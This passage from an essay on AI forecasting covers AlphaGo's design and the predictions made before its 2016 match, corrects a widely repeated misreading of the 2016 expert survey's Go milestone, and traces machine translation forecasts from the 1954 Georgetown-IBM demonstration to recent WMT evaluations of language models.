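The first, the policy network, gives each legal move in a position a probability. DeepMind began by training it to imitate strong players, using more than 30 million moves from their games. The network guessed the next move, and training adjusted its connections to make the expert's actual move more probable. DeepMind then switched to self-play, in which the program learns from games against itself. Training now made moves from games it won more probable and moves from games it lost less probable, which shifted the aim from imitating experts to winning.

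The second, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on positions from self-play games and the results of those games. It gave Go programmers the measure of who is ahead that they had always lacked, without experts having to define "better shape".

During a game, the search used both networks. In choosing which move to try next, AlphaGo replaced the second term of the Monte Carlo rule with one proportional to the policy network's probability:

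Q + cP√N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the move's average result so far, P is its probability according to the policy network, and the other letters mean what they did before. A move with a probability of 40% starts with forty times the bonus of a move with 1%, so the search spends little time on moves that no strong player would consider. As n grows, the bonus shrinks and the results count for more. When the search reached the edge of the tree, AlphaGo averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one quickly simulated game. If the estimate was a 60% chance of winning and the simulated game was a win, the position scored 80%.

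Neither ingredient was new. Scientific American's *Computer Beats Go Champion for First Time* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher on neural networks, as saying that the main novelty was how DeepMind had combined them. The program also used some features that people had designed by hand for Go.

Finally, AlphaGo used a lot of hardware. Its largest version ran on 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), which are well suited to neural networks. Brundage found no other Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs, though Facebook's used up to 64 GPUs.

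### Predictions between the two matches

AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 behind closed doors on 5–9 October 2015. It was the first time a program had beaten a professional without a handicap. Fan won two of five informal games with shorter time limits. Google Research announced the result in *AlphaGo* on 27 January 2016, along with a match against Lee in March.

Morris (2016) points out that Fan was a 2-dan professional and Lee a 9-dan, so beating Fan did not imply that AlphaGo would beat Lee. Nature asked players and researchers what would happen in the March match, and Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reprints their answers. Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Toby Manning, who had refereed the October match, made no prediction, but said he had expected Fan to win and that Go players had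 thought professional level was about ten years away. David Silver of DeepMind had not bet on AlphaGo, but said the team would be "very disappointed" to lose.

Schaeffer said he would bet on Lee. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy with little experience, and noted that chess programs had taken eight years to go from first beating grandmasters regularly to defeating Kasparov. But he thought AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two, given more work and computing power. Fotland, who wrote Many Faces of Go, expected Lee to win but to be shocked at how strong AlphaGo was.

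Lee Sedol was confident that he could win "at least this time" (*Game over?*, 2016), but he was less sure about a match a year later (Youkyung Lee, *Human champion certain he'll beat AI at ancient Chinese game*, 2016). The computer scientist Bart Selman told the Future of Life Institute (2016) that superhuman play now seemed quite likely to be within reach.

On the eve of the match, Brundage published a forecast based on DeepMind's tests of AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware at two seconds per move. He extrapolated the relationship between hardware and rating to five minutes per move, 150 times as long, and estimated a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. Since DeepMind had also been improving the program for months, he gave AlphaGo "a very good chance" of winning. The forecast was right, but the result can't confirm his extrapolation because the program had changed since DeepMind's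 tests.

AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, according to Wikipedia's *Computer Go*. Schaeffer and Fotland had picked the wrong winner, but Schaeffer's estimate of a year or two was not far off. Schaeffer and Lee both seem to have judged the program mainly on its October games, but DeepMind kept training it over the next five months, which was long enough for it to improve considerably.

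### Did AlphaGo break the trend?

Fotland, who had been writing Go programs for decades, called the jump in performance "completely unexpected and unprecedented". Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master* likewise says that AlphaGo appeared suddenly and unexpectedly, whereas Deep Blue was the result of a long effort.

There had been signs of faster progress, though. In December 2014 Chris Maddison, Aja Huang and colleagues reported in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that a network trained to predict experts' moves could match a strong Monte Carlo program without searching. Some of them went on to build AlphaGo. During 2015 one or two researchers at Facebook built a program that combined a network with tree search, and it rose two or three ranks in a few months to a solid 5 dan on the KGS Go server. An experimental version of Zen, reportedly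 also using neural networks, briefly reached about 7 dan in January 2016.

Most of this evidence appeared after Coulom and Bostrom made their forecasts. Ten years was a defensible guess in the spring of 2014, when progress was slowing and the best programs were still four handicap stones weaker than the top professionals. It was much harder to defend by the end of 2015.

Brundage also argued that much of the remaining jump came from hardware, data and effort. The smallest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind tested, with 48 CPUs and one GPU, was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and the older Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest Zen. Adding hardware raised AlphaGo's rating from about 2,200 to well over 3,000. Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points higher is expected to win about 99 of 100 games. DeepMind also had 15 to 20 people on the project, far more than any earlier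 Go program that Brundage knew of. Allowing for these factors, he thought AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the trend, and he was unsure whether it had broken the trend at all.

The weak point in this argument is that extra hardware helps some programs more than others. MoGo ran on a supercomputer in 2008 and still needed a nine-stone handicap against a professional. Its software was much cruder than the programs of 2015, so the comparison is not decisive, but it shows that large computers alone had not been enough. The direct test, which Brundage himself suggested, would be to run Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. Without that test, we can't say how much of the 800 points an older program would have gained from the same machines.

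Even if Brundage is right about the causes, they do not excuse a wrong date, because anyone who forecasts when a program will beat the champion is also forecasting how much money and talent people will put into building it. Levy admitted that he had not expected Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, to take on Go. But according to Alex Champandard, whom Brundage cites, experts at a gathering on game AI about a year before the announcement generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. DeepMind had started its project around 2014, the year in which Coulom and Bostrom predicted that programs would need another decade to beat the champion.

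## The 2016 survey question on Go and how it was misreported

The experts who took the 2016 survey answered after AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, and they were forecasting something harder than that win, so AlphaGo could not have refuted them. In the popular version of events, AI experts predicted in 2015 that a program would need about 12 years, until roughly 2027, to beat the best Go players, and AlphaGo did it almost at once.

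### The wording

AlphaGo's match with Lee ended on 15 March 2016. Grace and colleagues began collecting answers seven weeks later, on 3 May. They asked 42 respondents to estimate when a program could beat the best Go players after "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to a note attached to the question, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had probably played 50,000 in his life.

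The milestone therefore concerns sample efficiency, or how much a learner learns from each example. AlphaGo had used about 2,000 times as many games as Lee. The estimate of 50,000 games for Lee is rough and probably too high, since he was 33 and would have had to play nearly five games a day from the age of five to reach it.

A program had publicly beaten a Go champion in March 2016, but it was still unknown whether one could do so with only as much practice as a human player gets. Several of the survey's other milestones also involve learning from limited data, such as recognising an object after seeing a single labelled picture of it.

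### Where 2015 and 2027 may have come from

The paper's table lists the milestone as "Go (same training as human)". Without the words in brackets, it becomes a forecast that gives a future date for something that had just happened. The timing of publication probably added to the confusion, since the paper first appeared in May 2017, the same month AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player.

The survey was probably misdated to 2015 because it went to researchers who had published at two conferences that year.

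The source of 2027 is less clear. The paper's abstract gives that year for driving a truck, and no figure for Go in the paper's final version, or in the fuller account by AI Impacts, works out at 2027. Someone may have misread a chart or confused two milestones, or the date may come from the paper's first version, which was public for about a year before the researchers revised it. The "12 years" is then the time from 2015 to 2027.

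The mistake matters because the misreported survey seems to show that experts' predictions were a decade too late, and people use it to argue that experts underestimate AI. Some experts, such as Coulom, did underestimate AI at Go, but the survey isn't an example of this.

### One set of answers, several dates

The survey did produce dates for the harder milestone, and they are a good example of how much a forecast can depend on the way researchers collect and combine it. Each respondent saw one of the two question forms. The raw medians were:

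| Question form | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-probability | 10% chance in 3.5 years | 50% chance in 8.5 years | 90% chance in 19.5 years |
| Fixed-years | 10% chance within 10 years | 25% chance within 20 years | 60% chance within 50 years |

The first group thought the milestone was 90% likely to be reached by the mid-2030s, while the second group thought it was 25% likely. The two groups differed only in the form of the question they were asked.

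Counted from mid-2016, the first group's 50% date is around the end of 2024, and the second group's is between 2036 and 2066. The aggregate forecast, which pools both groups, is 17.6 years, or about the start of 2034.

A rough reconstruction shows how the pooling works. Suppose that everyone who saw the fixed-probability form had given exactly the median answers, and likewise for the fixed-years form. There are then only two curves to average. A gamma curve with a shape parameter of 2.5 and a scale parameter of 4 years fits the first set of medians fairly well, giving probabilities of 12%, 49% and 92% where the answers were 10%, 50% and 90%. For the second set, a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 34 years give 10%, 24% and 60%, which is almost perfect. The curves and their average then look like this:

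| Years after the survey | Fixed-probability curve | Fixed-years curve | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22% | 4% | 13% |
| 10 | 58% | 10% | 34% |
| 15 | 81% | 17% | 49% |
| 20 | 92% | 24% | 58% |
| 30 | 99% | 38% | 68% |

The first curve passes 50% in the ninth year and the second in the forty-first, and their average reaches 50% after a little more than 15 years. Including the second question form therefore makes the date about seven years later, moving it from the end of 2024 to 2031. The published forecast is about two years later still, most likely because Grace and colleagues averaged the curves of individuals, some of whom expected a much longer wait than the median respondent.

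The averaged curve rises quickly while the first group's probability is rising and then flattens, because after 20 years almost all the remaining doubt belongs to the second group. In the reconstruction, "50% by 2034" is the average of one group that is nearly sure the milestone will have happened by then and another that thinks it unlikely. Readers could mistake it for the view of people who think the milestone is about 18 years off.

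The groups were also very small, with about 21 people in each if the forms were split evenly among the 42 respondents. A different sample from the same population could easily have moved either median by some years.

Whether the forecast looks good or bad depends on these choices. Suppose the milestone was still infeasible in mid-2026, ten years after the survey. The squared error used in the Brier score would be 0.34 for the first curve (0.58²), 0.01 for the second (0.10²) and 0.12 for the average. The first group would have done worse than someone who answered 50%, and the second would have done almost perfectly. The aggregate forecast puts the milestone another seven years away.

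The first group's 50% date has passed, even with an extra year for a lab to build the system, and no such program has appeared in public. If the survey was wrong about Go, it predicted the program too early, not too late as the popular story claims. But one missed date is weak evidence of an error, because a 50% date leaves an even chance that the program will not exist by then.

### Later rounds of the survey

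AI Impacts put the same question to new samples of researchers in later years. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, which compares the first two rounds milestone by milestone, the writer Scott Alexander gives the 2022 median answer as 2032. He gives the 2016 median as mid-2024, because he counts the 8.5 years from January 2016. The predicted date had therefore become 7.5 years later in six years, and the expected wait had grown from 8.5 years to ten.

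Alexander suspects that many respondents chose a wait that sounded reasonable for the problem's difficulty. If a group always says "about eight years", its predicted date moves a year later with each year that passes. Over all 32 milestones, the median shift between the two surveys was three years, half of what this habit alone would produce. Among the milestones whose dates moved later, only poker shifted further than Go, and Go's shift is larger than the habit can explain.

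Respondents may have learned something. By 2022, programs had been far stronger than any human for years and still trained on millions of games, so a pessimist had some reason to think that the problem was harder than it had looked or that nobody was working on it. But the samples also differed, and with a few dozen answers per milestone in 2016, the change could partly be noise.

The 2032 date is a median, so the comparable figure is 2024 or 2025. Comparing 2032 with the aggregate forecast of 2034 would suggest that researchers had become slightly more optimistic about Go, when the comparable figures show that they had become much less optimistic.

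The 2023 round had far more respondents, with around 250 estimates for each task. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, list the six tasks whose aggregate forecast was more than ten years away. Go is not among them, which puts its 50% date at about 2033 or earlier. They also compared the 50% dates from 2022 and 2023 after trimming extreme answers. Go's date moved about a year and a half earlier, but the 95% interval ran from 1.6 years later to 4.7 years earlier, so there may have been no change. Over the same year, the aggregate date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, so researchers' expectations about AI in general changed much more than their expectations about Go.

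AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which announces the results of the 2024 round, gives no date for Go.

### How many games programs have needed

AlphaGo had already exceeded the human limit on training games before it began playing against itself. It first learned to imitate expert moves from about 160,000 games, more than three times Lee's lifetime total, and self-play then built on that training.

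DeepMind's next program needed no human games. AlphaGo Zero, announced in October 2017, began by making random moves against itself. It had one neural network where AlphaGo had two, and the network produced two outputs for each position: a probability p for every move, and an estimate v of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. During each self-play game, a tree search guided by the network looked at many continuations and arrived at a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game was over and the result z was known, training adjusted the network to reduce

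(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

where the sum runs over the possible moves a. (There was also a small penalty to keep the network's connections from growing too strong.) The first term gets smaller as the network's estimate of the result gets closer to the truth. The second gets smaller as its move probabilities approach those found by the search. A better network then makes the next search better, which in turn gives the network something better to copy.

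AlphaGo Zero learned more from each game than AlphaGo did in self-play, because it had a separate target for every position: the result of its search from that position. AlphaGo's self-play rewarded every move in a won game, including the blunders.

DeepMind reported that a version trained for three days played 4.9 million games and then won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee. It had overtaken that program after a day and a half, so perhaps 2.5 million games were enough. A larger version trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

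KataGo, an open-source program that David Wu described in 2019, learned in much the same way, but its network also had to predict which player would end up owning each of the board's 361 points. The result alone gives very little information about a game of 200 moves, whereas a map of final ownership shows where the game was won and lost. In its first main run, KataGo played about 4.2 million games and became stronger than ELF OpenGo, a Facebook program with a perfect record against top professionals.

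| Player | Games | Multiple of Lee's total |
|---|---|---|
| Lee Sedol | about 50,000 | 1 |
| AlphaGo, as estimated in the survey | about 100 million | 2,000 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 4.9 million | 98 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | 29 million | 580 |
| KataGo, 2019 run | 4.2 million | 84 |

The number of games fell by a factor of about 20 between AlphaGo and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero, if the survey's estimate for AlphaGo is right. Extrapolating from these figures to 50,000 would be a mistake, because Wu was trying to save computing power, and playing games was only one of the things that used it. Later versions of KataGo trained on many more games, because its developers wanted a stronger program and could always generate more games.

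No published program appears to have reached champion strength at Go on 50,000 games or fewer. Research on learning from little practice has mostly used Atari video games, where a standard limit on playing time makes results easy to compare. The lack of a public success at Go is especially weak evidence that the task is infeasible, because champion-level Go programs have been free for years, and a lab that spent a year reaching that level with fewer games would have a scientific result but not a stronger program.

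### What would settle it

A lab that did try would soon find gaps in the question's wording. The first is what counts as a game. Self-play games obviously count, and human games the program learns from should too, since otherwise the limit would mean little. The moves a program searches while playing are more like a person thinking ahead, which the question doesn't limit. But during training, a program could also play out whole games within its search and learn from them, which would amount to self-play.

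It is harder to decide whether a program should count if it learns from another program's experience. Suppose a lab trained a new network on 50,000 games played by KataGo, along with KataGo's judgement of every position. That might well be enough to beat a professional, particularly if the network was combined with a search. The new program would have trained on no more games than Lee played, but it would have copied judgements that KataGo took millions of games to form. This could meet the literal wording of the question. However, it would show only that skill at Go can be transferred to a new program using few games, which is much less interesting than showing that a machine can acquire the skill from few games in the first place.

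Pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of general material, raises the same difficulty. A language model trained on much of the internet has learned from Go textbooks, commentaries and very likely a great many game records. Lee also learned from teachers, books and other people's games, none of which count toward the 50,000, so it would be unfair to deny a machine the same kind of help.

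The Go question is more naturally read as allowing training on chess, mathematics and prose about Go than as forbidding all outside training, because it restricts only the number of games and compares Lee's games with AlphaGo's. The neighbouring questions could suggest the stricter reading. The milestone on one-shot image recognition explicitly allows training on labelled images of other objects, and the one on playing an unfamiliar computer game allows training on other games, but the Go question has no such sentence. Under the more natural reading, any record of a Go game counts towards the 50,000, whether it reached the model in a database or on a web page. A lab would then have to search its pretraining data for game records and either remove them or add them up.

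The Go question also needs a clearer standard of play. It said only "defeat", without giving a number of games or defining the best players, whereas the StarCraft question specified winning at least half the games against the best players. A match of ten even games against players near the top of the world rankings would be enough, as long as the lab announced it in advance and published its count of training games. Eight or more wins would be hard to attribute to luck, since a program equal to its opponents would win that many only about one time in twenty.

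## Translation: from the 1954 demonstration to language models

Translation has no clear winner, as a game of Go does, so whether a machine translates as well as a person depends on which person it is compared with, which languages and texts are used, and who judges the results. The best-known early forecast, made in 1954, was too optimistic by any standard. The 2016 survey asked about a modest standard, and its predicted date was close to correct.

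### The Georgetown-IBM demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University invited reporters to IBM's headquarters in New York to watch a computer translate Russian into English. A typist who knew no Russian punched the sentences, spelled in Roman letters, onto cards, and the computer printed English versions within seconds. One read "We transmit thoughts by means of speech."

The program had a vocabulary of 250 words and six rules. Its dictionary listed one or two English equivalents for each Russian word, along with numerical codes that determined when a rule applied. IBM's press release gave the example of "major general", which is *gyeneral mayor* in Russian, with the words reversed. The entry for *mayor* carried the code 110, which made the program check whether the word before it carried the code 21. *Gyeneral* did, so the program swapped the two. Other rules chose between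 two English equivalents based on a neighbouring word, or left a word out.

The historian John Hutchins, in *The Georgetown-IBM Experiment Demonstrated in January 1954* (2004), describes how the team carefully selected more than 60 sentences, along with the vocabulary and rules, so that the demonstration contained only words and constructions the program could handle.

Léon Dostert, who led the Georgetown side, predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" machines might well be converting meaning between several languages in important fields. This prediction was more cautious than its reputation suggests. On a generous reading, it came true in 1963 and 1964, when Georgetown's system began to produce rough translations of Russian science for research centres in Italy and the United States. That was nine or ten years later, two to three times as long as Dostert expected. If he is taken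 to have meant translations as good as a person's, the wait was nearly seventy years.

### Bar-Hillel's box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli philosopher, became the first full-time researcher on machine translation in 1951, at MIT. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (1960), he argued that the field's main goal, fully automatic translation of high quality, could never be achieved. His argument rests on a short story in which a boy called John looks for his toy box and finds it. The next sentence of the story is "The box was in the pen."

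In Bar-Hillel's example, "The box was in the pen", the box is a toy box, and "pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Many languages have separate words for these, so a translator has to choose. Grammar doesn't help, because both meanings are nouns that fit the sentence. A reader chooses correctly by knowing that toy boxes are larger than writing pens and smaller than playpens, a fact that dictionaries and grammars don't contain. Bar-Hillel concluded that a translating machine would need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary. He called this idea "surely utterly chimerical", because there is no end to the facts that people know and can infer.

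He was mostly right about what translation requires, but wrong to think that no machine could have it. Large language models, which learn by predicting the next word in enormous quantities of text, have absorbed many facts of this kind without anyone listing them. The Winograd schema challenge tests similar knowledge. In one example, a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because "it" is too big, and only knowledge of the world can show what "it" refers to. Programs passed 90% on this test in 2019. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues reviewed it in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2023), but they doubt that the result shows common sense in general.

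### The ALPAC report

The US agencies that paid for most of this machine translation research asked for a review in 1964. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), led by John Pierce of Bell Labs, published *Language and Machines* in 1966, after the government had spent about $20 million. It found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and about twice as expensive as human translation, and that there was no shortage of translators. When Georgetown tried to produce usable translations in 1962, eight years after the demonstration, people had to correct the output, and the corrected versions took slightly longer and cost more than ordinary human translations. The committee described early results on simple or selected text as "deceptively encouraging".

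ALPAC also forecast that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". American funding collapsed and stayed low for more than a decade.

The forecast was right if "useful" meant translating general scientific text with no need for correction, but a program can be useful without meeting that standard. The US Air Force began using a program called Systran in 1970 to scan Russian technical papers. From 1977, the Canadian government used Météo to translate weather bulletins from English into French with little human correction. Météo succeeded much as the 1954 program had, by handling a small vocabulary and a few kinds of sentence, but weather bulletins are actually written that way.

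### Statistical translation and Kurzweil's telephones

In the late 1980s a group at IBM gave up on hand-written rules. Brown and colleagues, in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), proposed learning from existing translations, such as the proceedings of the Canadian parliament in English and French. For a source sentence s, their program looks for the translation t with the highest value of

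P(t) × P(s | t)

The first term is the probability of t as a sentence of the target language, which the program estimates from how often short runs of words occur. The second is the probability that t would correspond to s, which it estimates from the paired texts.

Bar-Hillel's sentence shows what this method could and could not do. A program translating it into French has to choose between *stylo* (writing pen) and *parc* (playpen). Suppose, using invented figures, that the English word "pen" corresponds to *stylo* 50% of the time that *stylo* appears, and to *parc*, which usually means a park, only 1% of the time. The second term then favours *stylo* by 50 to 1. The first term favours *parc*, because French writers mention boxes in playpens or parks more often than boxes in writing pens. The program gets the sentence right only if the first term favours *parc* by more than 50 to 1. Word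 counts therefore gave statistical programs a little knowledge of the world, but they covered only a few neighbouring words at a time.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known forecasts of this period. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he predicted that by 2009 people would commonly use telephones that translated between the speakers' languages, for many pairs of languages. Such telephones were not in common use by then. The Japanese operator NTT Docomo started a call translation service in 2012, and Microsoft released a preview of Skype Translator for English and Spanish at the end of 2014. Even if the Skype preview counts as common use, which is a generous reading, the prediction took about 15 years to come true instead of 10. In 2011, Kurzweil told the Huffington Post that machines would translate as well as people by 2029.

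### What the 2016 respondents forecast

Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when a machine could translate about as well as a person who is fluent in both languages "but unskilled at translation". The machine had to do this for most types of text and "most popular languages", including difficult ones such as Czech, Chinese and Arabic. A fluent but unskilled person understands the original and can write correct, if awkward, sentences. A professional is also expected to keep terms consistent, match the tone and look up what they don't know.

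The 2024 date was for amateur translation, but the paper did not make this obvious. Its abstract lists "translating languages (by 2024)" among the activities in which AI will outperform humans, and the caption to its main chart describes every milestone as matching or beating expert or professional performance. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, noticed the discrepancy and pointed it out to its readers.

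The aggregate forecast of the 42 people who saw the question was 8 years, or mid-2024. AI Impacts reports that their raw medians were 3 years for a 10% chance, 7 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. Those who saw the fixed-years form gave a 50% chance within 10 years, 65% within 20 and 94.5% within 50. The three-year gap between the two forms' 50% dates was much smaller than the gap for Go.

Individuals disagreed more than the two groups did. A reanalysis by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, shows that 26 of the 42 respondents were asked the fixed-probability form of the question. Their estimates of the time until a 50% chance ranged from 2 to 40 years, with the middle half between 5 and 12.

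In September 2016, less than three months after the survey closed, Google announced that it was replacing the statistical system behind Google Translate with a neural network, which reads the whole sentence before translating it. On short, simple sentences, Google's raters found 60% fewer errors on average than in the old system's translations. Machine learning researchers had been working on such networks since 2014, so the survey's respondents probably allowed for some of this improvement, but they had not yet seen it in a product.

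### How the date moved in later surveys

In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues put the question to a new sample and to some of the people who had answered in 2016. They changed the condition from "feasible" to "achieved and made public", which is easier to check and should come somewhat later.

| Respondents | Year asked | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sample (42) | 2016 | Feasible | 2024.4 |
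| New sample (32) | 2019 | Achieved and public | 2025.8 |
| Ten people asked twice, first answer | 2016 | Feasible | 2024.0 |
| The same ten, second answer | 2019 | Achieved and public | 2029.0 |

These are all averages of the respondents' curves, as in the original paper. Zhang and colleagues prefer a different way of combining the curves, which gives 2025.5 for the new sample.

The change of event could explain why the new sample's date is only about a year and a half later, but it probably can't explain the five-year shift among the ten people who answered twice. Nine of them had the fixed-probability form, and their median wait for an even chance doubled from 5 years to 10, even though three years had passed and Google's neural system had arrived in between. They may have used the new systems and noticed the mistakes. With only ten people, the shift could also be chance. One person in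 the new sample answered "zero years" even for a 90% chance, and so thought machines already met the standard in 2019.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the 2016 questions almost unchanged. In the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues again asked about every original task, including any they thought AI had already achieved. Translation is not among the tasks with an aggregate forecast of more than ten years, so its 50% date was no later than about 2033. This limit is very loose, since the evidence below suggests that machines had probably met the standard by the time of the 2023 survey.

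### The dispute over human parity

In March 2018 Microsoft claimed human parity for translating news from Chinese into English. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan et al., 2018) defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for machine and human translations. Paid bilingual crowd workers scored translations from 0 to 100, one sentence at a time. The machine's translations and a set by professionals both scored about 69.

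Within months, two groups had reanalysed Microsoft's translations and rejected the claim. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk, in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), asked professional translators which of two versions they preferred. The translators judged accuracy against the Chinese text and fluency from the English alone. They saw either single sentences or whole articles.

| Comparison | Preferred machine | No preference | Preferred human |
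|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Accuracy, whole articles | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole articles | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, the machine's lead could have been due to chance, which agrees with Microsoft's finding. For whole articles, they preferred the accuracy of the human translation in 104 of the 178 comparisons where they had a preference. A split this uneven would occur only about 3% of the time if the two were equally good. Microsoft's system translated each sentence separately, so it could give the same thing different names in one article, and a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice this. The professionals preferred the human translations for fluency even when they rated single sentences, so that result doesn't depend on context.

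Toral, Castilho and colleagues, in *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), found another problem. Half of the "Chinese" test sentences were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler than original writing and easier to translate back. On the sentences first written in Chinese, the human translations were rated higher than the machine's. Toral and colleagues also compared professional translators with other bilinguals as judges. The professionals agreed with each other about twice as often, after allowing for chance, and were better at telling the human translations from the machine's. The human translations also contained mistakes, so Microsoft's system had only matched fairly weak human work.

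A larger study, Freitag and colleagues' *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), found the same result for other systems. Professional translators marked every error in translations from a 2020 competition, with most major errors counting 5 points and most minor ones 1. From English into German, the best human version averaged 0.75 error points per segment of text and the best machine version averaged 2.02. Crowd workers had rated some of the same machines above some of the human translators.

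This dispute was about the professional standard. By the amateur standard of the 2016 survey, the same results are rather favourable to the machines. If bilingual crowd workers can't tell a system's translations from a professional's, at least when judging one sentence at a time, those translations may well be as good as what the crowd workers would have written themselves.

### The WMT competitions since language models

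Freitag and colleagues used the annual competition of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares the leading systems on texts that are new to them. The competition now includes general-purpose language models alongside dedicated translation systems. Professional annotators do most of the judging. They highlight each error, mark it as minor or major, and then score the passage from 0 to 100.

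Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report on the 2024 round *The LLM Era Is Here but MT Is Not Solved Yet*, where LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation. The round covered 11 language pairs and texts ranging from news and social media to speech and fiction. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not built specifically for translation, was among the best systems in nine of the pairs. In some pairs, annotators could not distinguish the best systems from the human translation in quality, but they still rated the human translation higher in others, most clearly for Icelandic.

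By 2025 ordinary texts no longer separated the best translation systems well. Kocmi and colleagues subtitled that year's report *Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets*, and picked passages they expected to be hard to translate. They gave the systems whole documents, so the old complaint about isolated sentences no longer applied. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was in the leading group for most of the language pairs that people judged. The texts were harder than in 2024, so the two years' scores can't be compared directly.

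The 2025 round also included Bhojpuri, an Indian language with about 50 million speakers, and Maasai, a language of Kenya and Tanzania with very little text online. Even the leading systems translated poorly into Maasai. *ChatGPT MT* (Robinson et al., 2023) had found the same weakness on a larger scale. Across about 200 languages, ChatGPT did worse than a conventional translation system in 84% of them. Newer models have improved, but how well they translate a language still depends on how much text exists in it.

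### Was 2024 right?

For the amateur standard, probably yes, and if anything slightly late.

*Benchmarking GPT-4 against Human Translators* (Yan and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test. It compared GPT-4 with human translators of varying experience on news, technology and biomedical texts in three language pairs: Chinese–English, Russian–English and Chinese–Hindi. Experts marked the errors and found that GPT-4 made about as many as the junior translators and more than the senior ones. A junior translator has at least some training and practice, so matching one should be harder than matching a fluent bilingual who has neither.

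GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about seven years after the survey. This matches the raw median and is a year earlier than the aggregate forecast. A task counted as feasible once a lab could build the system within a year, so translation became feasible before GPT-4's release. One could argue for 2020 or 2021 based on news translation alone, but the systems of those years handled dialogue, slang and long documents less well.

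This verdict could be wrong for several reasons. Yan and colleagues tested no fiction or casual conversation, and nobody seems to have compared machines with untrained bilinguals across the full range of texts and languages. Machines also fail differently from people. A model may translate ten pages better than an amateur would and then leave out a paragraph without warning, and average error scores are little help in deciding how much that should count.

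The phrase "most popular languages" is also ambiguous. It could mean the few languages with the most speakers or the majority of all popular languages, and popularity could be measured by number of speakers or by use online. The question gives Czech as an example. Bhojpuri has several times as many speakers as Czech but far less text for a model to learn from. None of these readings covers all 200 languages in Robinson and colleagues' study, so poor results in Maasai don't show that the milestone was missed.

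2024 was too early a date for machines to match professional translators. In that year's WMT round, human translations still ranked ahead in some languages, and GPT-4 still made more errors than senior translators. Machine translation was particularly weak on fiction. Karpinska and Iyyer (2023) found that a language model translated novels better when given a whole paragraph at once, but it still made critical errors, including leaving out content.

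It is harder to say how much too early the forecast was, because professional translators vary in skill. For routine text between well-served languages, the best systems of 2025 were about as good as the translators that WMT hires. They had not reached the level of a good literary or legal translator, whose clients pay partly for the assurance that nothing is missing. The survey didn't ask about professionals, so its respondents shouldn't be judged by this standard. Kurzweil's forecast of 2029 is a better one to test against it, and that date is still three years away.

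### Films and Rosetta stones

The survey had two harder translation milestones, both about learning a language from limited material.

In the first, a system has to translate speech in a new language after learning it only from films subtitled in that language. It can use any number of films, as well as ordinary training data for other languages. The subtitles show which written words go with which sounds, but no film provides a translation. Grace and colleagues give an aggregate forecast of 10 years, or mid-2026, based on 38 respondents.

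Within two years of the survey, researchers had built programs that learned to translate without any example translations. Artetxe and colleagues described one method in *Unsupervised Neural Machine Translation* (2018). Their program takes a real sentence in language A, translates it badly into language B, and then trains itself to recover the original from the bad translation. It does the same in the other direction. As translation in one direction improves, it produces better training material for the other. In 2022 Google added 24 languages to Google Translate, including Bhojpuri, using a system that had seen text in those languages but no translations of it.

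A lab could have combined this with speech recognition trained on the subtitled films. The question doesn't specify a level of quality, so the task was very likely feasible by 2022, about four years before the 50% date. No lab appears to have tried it with films alone. Labs had little reason to, since most languages with a large film industry also have plenty of translated text.

The other milestone, named after the Rosetta Stone, requires a system to match a team of human experts at translating a difficult, newly discovered language into English. The system can learn the language only from one document that exists in both languages and contains every word it needs. The aggregate forecast, from 35 respondents, was 16.6 years, or early 2033. In both groups, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years. Although averaging the individual curves had made the Go date later than the first group's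 median, it made this date earlier than either group's because some respondents expected a much shorter wait than the median one.

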